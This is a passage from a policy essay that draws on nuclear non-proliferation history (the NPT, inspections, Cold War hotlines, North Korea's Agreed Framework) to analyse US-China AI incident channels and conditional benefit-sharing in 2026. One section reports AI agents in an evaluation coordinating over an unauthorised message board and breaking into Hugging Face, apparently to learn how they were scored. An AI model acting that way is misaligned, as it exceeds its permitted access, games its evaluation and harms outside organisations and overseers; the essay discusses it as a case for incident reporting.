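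Fuhrmann (2009) finds in *Spreading Temptation* that even training scientists or supplying research and power reactors makes a country more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually get them, especially if it also faces a security threat. He concludes that no nuclear help is "proliferation-proof". In 2014, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar link between weapons programmes and technical aid from the IAEA, which works to prevent such programmes.

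Other scholars disputed Fuhrmann's claim, and Kroenig was among those who responded to it in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that a nuclear power programme increases a country's technical ability but also makes a secret weapons project easier to notice and sanctions more costly. Fuhrmann's own results are mixed. According to Stafford and Trager, he also found that NPT members were less likely to start a weapons programme.

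### Why cause is hard to establish

Countries don't receive nuclear help at random. A government that wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for reactors and training, and suppliers have their own reasons to agree. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann, 2009), a study of more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, found that suppliers' concern about proliferation explained very little about which countries got help. Kroenig's earlier work found that states tend to give sensitive nuclear help to countries that share an enemy with them. Those countries often have the most reason to want a bomb.

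An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 20 of 100 countries want a bomb, and 30% of those 20 eventually build one whether or not they get help. The other 80 never do. Ten countries from each group receive help.

| | Countries | Countries that build a bomb | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received help | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| Received no help | 80 | 3 | 3.75% |

Countries that received nuclear help could look four times as likely to acquire a bomb even if the help made no difference, because governments that already want one may be more likely to seek help. Kroenig reduces this problem by comparing similar countries, but he can't remove it because nobody can measure how badly a government wants a bomb. He also separately analysed the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, all of which presumably wanted a bomb to some degree. Among them, sensitive help was still associated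 with a 338% higher risk of acquiring one. This is probably his best evidence that the help itself matters.

Selection effects can also make sharing look safer than it is. After 1974, suppliers gave most civilian help to countries willing to accept inspections, and a government that had already decided against the bomb lost little by accepting them. If such a country stays without nuclear weapons, observers may credit the aid for a decision the government made before receiving it. Gibbons's case studies help because they examine why governments joined, though officials may have had more than one reason and may not have recorded them all.

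The findings of Kroenig and Gibbons are compatible, because the same help can make a country more able to build a bomb but less willing to do so. A plutonium plant helps a country to build a bomb and keeps working if the supplier leaves. A power station that needs imported fuel gives the supplier something to withhold every year. The nuclear record therefore favours ongoing benefits that a supplier can stop over equipment and know-how that it can't take back. It also suggests offering aid only if inspectors can see the whole programme, as suppliers learned from their experience with India.

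### Aid, alliances, inspections and pressure

Aid was rarely the only thing that changed when a country gave up a route to the bomb.

| Country | Civilian help | Nuclear-armed ally | Outside pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | American reactors and loans | United States | Strong, from the United States | Dropped plans for a French plutonium plant in 1976 |
| Egypt | Western reactors on offer | None | Some, and it made peace with Israel in 1979 | Ratified the NPT in 1981 |
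| Ukraine | Reactor fuel from Russia | None, only assurances | Strong, from the United States and Russia | Gave up inherited Soviet warheads by 1996 |
| India | Canadian reactor, American training | None | Little before 1974 | Nuclear explosion in 1974 |
| Pakistan | A Canadian reactor, then sensitive Chinese help | None it could rely on | American sanctions, waived for most of the 1980s | First weapon around 1990 |

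South Korea shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of sharing nuclear technology. The United States threatened to withhold reactor financing and hinted that the alliance was at risk. Aid, protection and pressure all came from the same government and all discouraged a weapons program, so historians can't say which would have been enough alone.

Alliances probably explain much of why more countries did not acquire nuclear weapons. Kroenig's estimate implies that a defence pact with a nuclear power cuts the risk of acquiring the bomb by more than 80%. But the estimate is statistically weak, and he found no clear effect among countries that already had weapons programmes. West Germany, Japan and South Korea all had the industry to build nuclear weapons and were under American protection.

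**Inspections** alone have a mixed record. Iraq belonged to the NPT and hosted regular inspections while it ran a secret weapons programme. Inspectors had been visiting the sites that Iraq declared, and they uncovered the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

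Pressure works best when the country applying it is willing to put its other goals at risk. Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, finds that Washington may have to do this to convince a country that the whole relationship is in danger, and that it has often failed to do so. In the 1980s, for example, the United States needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, so it kept sending aid while Pakistan developed the bomb.

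Stafford and Trager say civilian aid played an important part in persuading Egypt and Ukraine. That seems reasonable for Egypt. Ukraine's reactors did need the fuel, but its government cared at least as much about security, which was harder to deliver than technology. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia seized Crimea 20 years later and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine never had full control over the warheads, so keeping them might not have protected it, but other governments can see that Russia broke its promise.

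### North Korea's missing reactors

North Korea is the most direct test of trading technology for restraint, because the terms were explicit. It joined the NPT in 1985 in return for power stations that the Soviet Union promised but never built. In 1994 it made a similar deal with the United States, the Agreed Framework, under which it would freeze its plutonium programme and allow inspectors to verify the freeze. In return, an international consortium would build it two modern power reactors, with a target date of 2003, and the United States would arrange deliveries of 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running.

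The freeze held for eight years, which was a success. But each side gave the other reason to doubt its commitment. Congress disliked the deal, fuel deliveries were often late, and builders didn't pour the first concrete for a reactor until 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea was getting technology from Pakistan to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb and one that inspectors at its plutonium plant couldn't see. The deal collapsed at the end of 2002. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

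The reactors were a well-chosen benefit in principle, because they were meant to be hard to misuse and North Korea would have depended on imported fuel to run them. But the supplier took so long to provide them that North Korea never had much to lose by cheating, and the freeze covered only one of the two ways to make a bomb.

### The treaty in 2026

The NPT still has 191 parties, but it is under more strain than at any time since the Cold War. Its members hold a review conference every five years. On 22 May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third conference in a row, as the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports. The next conference is due in 2031.

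The immediate dispute was about Iran. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the United States wanted a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The treaty's five recognised nuclear powers, which agree on little else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the deadlock to their resistance as well as the war. An early draft also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but negotiators dropped it.

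Iran joined the NPT, accepted inspections and claimed the right to civilian technology under Article IV. But it also enriched uranium close to weapons grade, which had no convincing civilian purpose, and the IAEA's board found that it had broken its inspection agreement. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants. Nuclear sites came under attack again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

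The attacks badly damaged the plants but left the outside world knowing less about the programme. Iran hasn't let inspectors into the bombed sites since June 2025, and nobody outside Iran can account for its highly enriched uranium (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Inspectors have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The only part of the programme still open to them is the part that depends most on foreign help, the Bushehr power station, which Russia completed and supplies with fuel. They visited no other site in the latest quarter.

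Iranian politicians are now debating whether to leave the treaty. *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty* (John, 2026) reports that many lawmakers think staying in will "bring nothing but losses", and *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the debate continued in November. Other governments could conclude either that a country that comes close to a bomb without finishing it invites attack, or that inspections give an enemy a list of targets. The second conclusion would make governments less willing to accept any agreement that relies on inspecting declared sites, including one on data centres.

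The suppliers also have less influence than they did in the 1970s. Gibbons warns that countries can now buy from suppliers that care less about non-proliferation. Egypt, for example, has turned to Russia for its nuclear power station and hasn't accepted the Additional Protocol.

### The race that sharing never touched

The NPT restrained countries that didn't have the bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union, which were racing each other, made no comparable sacrifice, and neither offered the other civilian technology in exchange for stopping. Article VI obliged both to negotiate on disarmament but set no deadline or limit on warheads. The Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 12,000 warheads in 1970, the year the treaty took effect, to about 40,000 in 1986.

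When the United States and the Soviet Union did hold back, they used other methods. They limited missiles that each side could count from space, and later cut their arsenals as the Cold War ended. START I, signed in 1991, allowed each side about 6,000 deployed strategic warheads. Its successor, New START, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Russia and China say the United States failed to take up a Russian offer to keep to the limits for another year.

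The closest example of a country being paid for nuclear restraint came after the arms race was over. From 1993 to 2013, the United States paid Russia about $17 billion for uranium from some 20,000 dismantled warheads and used it to fuel American power stations. The arrangement made both countries safer, but Russia badly needed the money and had already decided that it didn't need the warheads.

Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. The superpowers could then make a joint offer to other countries. The United States and China might one day agree on limits to AI between themselves, then offer other countries access in return for keeping to those limits. The NPT is a useful precedent for the offer to other countries. The Baruch Plan is the closest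 nuclear precedent for the initial agreement, in which the leader would have to persuade its main rival to stop.

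## Bringing the United States, China and other states to an agreement

The United States and China would have to agree first, because limits that left out either would miss much of the world's frontier AI development. But neither government could carry out an agreement alone, because companies own most of the systems, a few other countries make the chips, and many more could host data centres.

| Party | What it wants | What it could block |
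|---|---|---|
| Washington | To stay ahead, avoid disasters and keep powerful models from terrorists | Limits on American systems, and any easing of chip controls |
| Beijing | A say in the rules, control at home and better chips | Limits on Chinese systems, and inspections in China |
| AI companies | Freedom to sell and to keep secrets, though some want a common slowdown | New laws, through lobbying, and honest reporting of incidents |
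| Chip-supplying states | Sales, and good relations with Washington | Tracking of chips, and sanctions on a state that cheats |
| States without frontier AI | Reliable access and a voice | Support at the United Nations, and inspection of data centres they host |

A president can set up a hotline without Congress, but a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A successor can drop any agreement short of a treaty, as Donald Trump dropped the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump also opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

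*China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi wants China and the United States to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that Chinese officials also worry about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. Lonergan adds that Beijing sees AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. That view gives Chinese leaders a reason to control AI whatever Washington does, but it could also make them less willing to let foreigners inspect their systems.

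### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The two presidents reached their understanding on nuclear launch decisions later that year, but the Geneva talks didn't continue under the next American administration. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how the talks were staffed.

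Trump and Xi agreed to restart government talks when Trump visited China in May 2026. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng for trade talks in New York and proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents. The proposal left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during that round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

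Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on 26 September both governments published the results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical:

| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
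| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Alerts | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text doesn't use the term. The two governments probably mean the same thing, but if an official thought the American text covered only superintelligence in the researchers' sense, they could conclude that an accident with an ordinary model didn't count. Agreeing on what counts as an incident would solve this more easily than agreeing on what to call the technology.

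On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two countries should cooperate to reduce risks while continuing to compete. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control, and said the channel between them would carry direct warnings of serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Our interests will not always coincide." He did not commit to slowing AI development.

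It's unclear whether officials held the separate exchange promised for November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for more coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) doesn't mention a session of the dialogue or an agreed mechanism.

Bessent announced the most specific result on 20 November, when he said the leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 understanding, which covers only nuclear weapons, but Xinhua's account doesn't mention it. Bessent first said the agreement covered "any military decisions", then only "major" operations. A ship's gun that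 fires automatically at an incoming missile would break the first version but probably not the second.

On the same day as the Trump-Xi meeting, the two leaders and Vladimir Putin promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), doesn't mention AI, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that it sets no timetable.

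Lonergan is right to treat the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Neither provides for sharing benefits, since both texts mention benefits only as a subject for discussion.

Another weakness is that the first AI dialogue took place within the trade talks. This gave it the attention of senior officials close to both leaders, but a new tariff dispute could end the dialogue. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months at the September summit. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, which might be a better place for warnings that concern armed forces.

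### What hotlines and rules at sea achieved

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after important messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. It was a text link rather than a telephone. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson sent aircraft towards it and used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders that they were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet forces nearby might have had to guess the aircraft's purpose.

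A 1971 agreement is closer to an AI alert system. It required each superpower to notify the other of some missile tests, and to tell it immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The agreement was useful because it specified what officials had to report, which the 2026 texts don't do.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 went further by regulating behaviour. Soviet and American warships had been shadowing each other so closely that some collided. The two navies agreed not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships, to use standard signals, and to meet regularly to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common, and the agreement survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. It worked partly because captains on both sides could see violations and neither navy wanted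 a collision.

It didn't stop a government that wanted a confrontation. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow disputed their right to be there. None of these measures reduced the number of weapons either.

The record with China is worse. After an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American officials struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority. China's defence minister declined a call in February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan. Chinese strategists have long argued that crisis hotlines make it safer for American forces to operate close to China, which China wants to discourage.

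The same could happen to the AI channel. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for "a habit of talking". Regular test messages and meetings between the same officials would help build that habit, since people are more likely to answer a call from someone they know.

### Applying the channel to the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Chinese companies are among those that share models on the platform, so the break-in could have affected China too. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

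The alert channel didn't exist yet. If it had, OpenAI would probably have been the first to know its own agents were responsible, while Hugging Face could have seen an intruder without knowing who it was. OpenAI would have had to tell the US government, and an official would have had to decide whether to tell China. The Treasury, which negotiated the channel, doesn't normally handle cyberattacks. Public statements don't identify who will staff the channel or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

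A useful set of alerts might have looked like this:

| When | What the United States could have sent | What China could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Within hours of identifying the agents | A statement that no government ordered the attack, the network addresses used, and whether the agents were still running | Block the addresses and search its own networks for them |
| The next day | Which accounts and files the agents had reached | Warn Chinese companies, replace passwords and check downloaded models for changes |
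| Some weeks later | The cause, and how OpenAI had changed its tests | Look for the same fault in Chinese laboratories |

The first message would matter most if the agents had reached a Chinese power company or military supplier. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that governments could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation. An early warning would give Chinese officials another explanation for the incident before they decided how to respond.

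China wouldn't have to believe such a message, since a government could attack on purpose and then use the channel to call the attack an accident. If the United States said that OpenAI had shut down the agents and the intrusion stopped at once, China would know that somebody on the American side controlled the agents, but not who had ordered the attack. Logs from the evaluation would be better evidence, though they might expose OpenAI's methods and the weaknesses its agents had exploited. Sending network addresses but not a working attack would be a reasonable compromise.

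Companies and governments also have reasons to stay silent. Reporting an incident could bring lawsuits and embarrassment, and California sued OpenAI over the break-in in November. In 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl nuclear accident until Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. That year, governments agreed on a convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents that might affect other countries. An AI incident may leave no evidence as obvious as radiation, so the duty to report would have to begin with the companies.

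The two governments also need a threshold for alerting each other. They could require an alert when an AI system acts without its operator's permission and enters another organisation's network, or when the operator can't confirm that it has stopped the system. The Hugging Face break-in would meet the first condition. If every small breach counted, officials might receive so many alerts that they missed the important ones.

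### Negotiating now or securing a lead first

Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that are being used in cyberattacks. He also thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. If he is right about chips, waiting could strengthen the American position, and a larger lead would give American companies more room to slow down for safety. China might also take American proposals more seriously once it saw that it couldn't catch up.

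Supporters of this approach can point to the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union walked out of talks in 1983 when NATO began deploying new American missiles in Europe, but in 1987 it agreed to scrap its own. But Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in between, so the deployment may not be the only reason the Soviet Union agreed.

Multiple-warhead missiles are a better example for the other side. The United States began deploying missiles with several independently aimed warheads in 1970, years before the Soviet Union could. The arms talks at the time produced no limit on them, partly because the United States valued its lead. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was deploying its own, on larger missiles that could carry more warheads, and American planners began to fear that their missile silos were vulnerable. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser,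 later said he wished he had thought more carefully about the consequences.

A growing lead could also make the bargain harder to reach. In Stafford and Trager's numerical example, a leader far enough ahead had no reason to share. China would know this and might demand more in advance, or give up on a deal and consider sabotage.

Securing a lead also means acting against the other party. On 16 November, days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in overseas data centres. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new curbs to test the improvement in relations. Chinese officials may doubt that Washington will offer better terms later if it spends the years before then trying to weaken China.

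Some people hold parts of both views. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that regulating frontier AI requires cooperation with China but also wants to prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power.

The case for waiting is much weaker for preparations than for limits. Agreeing on alerts or developing inspection equipment wouldn't make the United States lose its lead. Scher and colleagues expected secure monitoring chips to take two to five years to develop. If governments started in 2027, they might have the chips between 2029 and 2032. Taking two years to secure a lead first would push that back to between 2031 and 2034. Even a government that wants to negotiate from strength therefore has good reason to start this work now.

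### Bringing in other states

Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a broader agreement called the "Manchester Compact". On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI law.

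Britain got both the United States and China to sign a declaration at its 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, though it contained no binding limits. Besides these three countries, the G20 includes Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, so it covers some chip suppliers, possible data-centre hosts and large markets. Taiwan isn't a member, and the Netherlands takes part only through the European Union and as an occasional guest. Both would have to join any serious control on chips by another route, and China would object to treating Taiwan as a separate party.

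The G20 works by consensus, so Trump could block anything he considered global regulation. An agreement to disclose incidents has a better chance than an agreement on limits, because the United States has already agreed to an alert channel with China. Such an agreement could extend the same duty to other countries, whose hospitals and power companies are just as exposed to runaway agents.

The United Nations gives more countries a voice. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026, but Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes that summer's meetings as a sign of growing disagreement. A small group would probably have to agree on the technical rules before a larger one could endorse them. Countries shown a finished text may then feel, as many did about early drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that they are being asked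 to accept permanent inferiority.

### From alerts to conditional sharing

A plausible sequence would begin with steps that cost little and move on to those that require inspection and compensation.

| Stage | What governments would do | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Name duty officers, define an incident and exchange test messages | A government learns of a serious incident from the press, or one side suspends the channel over Taiwan or tariffs |
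| Military pledges | Publish one joint text on human control, then promise to stay out of each other's nuclear command networks | The two sides describe the pledge differently, or no order or procedure changes |
| Trial inspections | Let the other side count chips and test monitoring equipment at one data centre | The host allows access only to an unimportant site, or companies refuse to take part |
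| Limits with conditional sharing | Accept limits on frontier systems and release benefits as each side complies | Inspectors find undeclared chips, or promised benefits arrive years late |

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The first stage will have begun if they name the offices that will run the channel and define what counts as an incident, but another general statement about human control would add little.

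Each stage can help with the next. Officials who have handled a real alert will know whether the other side tells the truth under pressure, and a trial inspection can show which company secrets need protection before anyone signs an agreement on limits. Benefit-sharing comes last because the United States would have little reason to share benefits in return for restraint it couldn't check. Small shared projects, such as safety research, could start earlier to show that each side delivers what it promises.

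The sequence could also stop at the first stage. Leaders might present a hotline as proof that they had dealt with AI risk, then avoid constraints on their own programmes. Nine years passed between the Cold War hotline and the first limits on strategic missiles, and AI could change enormously over a similar period. The stages would therefore need to overlap, with work on inspection starting while diplomats were still negotiating the wording of military pledges.

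MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose much narrower talks. They recommend a modest exchange of technical practices on shared dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, without negotiating over export controls, open-source policy or access to American models. They also want each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts, partly because of how the 2024 Geneva meeting stalled.

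This is good advice for the first stage, because a dispute over chips could easily end a discussion of incident reports. But as a permanent rule, it would exclude most of what the United States could offer China in return for limits. Chinese negotiators might then keep sharing test methods, but they would have little reason to accept a ceiling on China's most capable systems.
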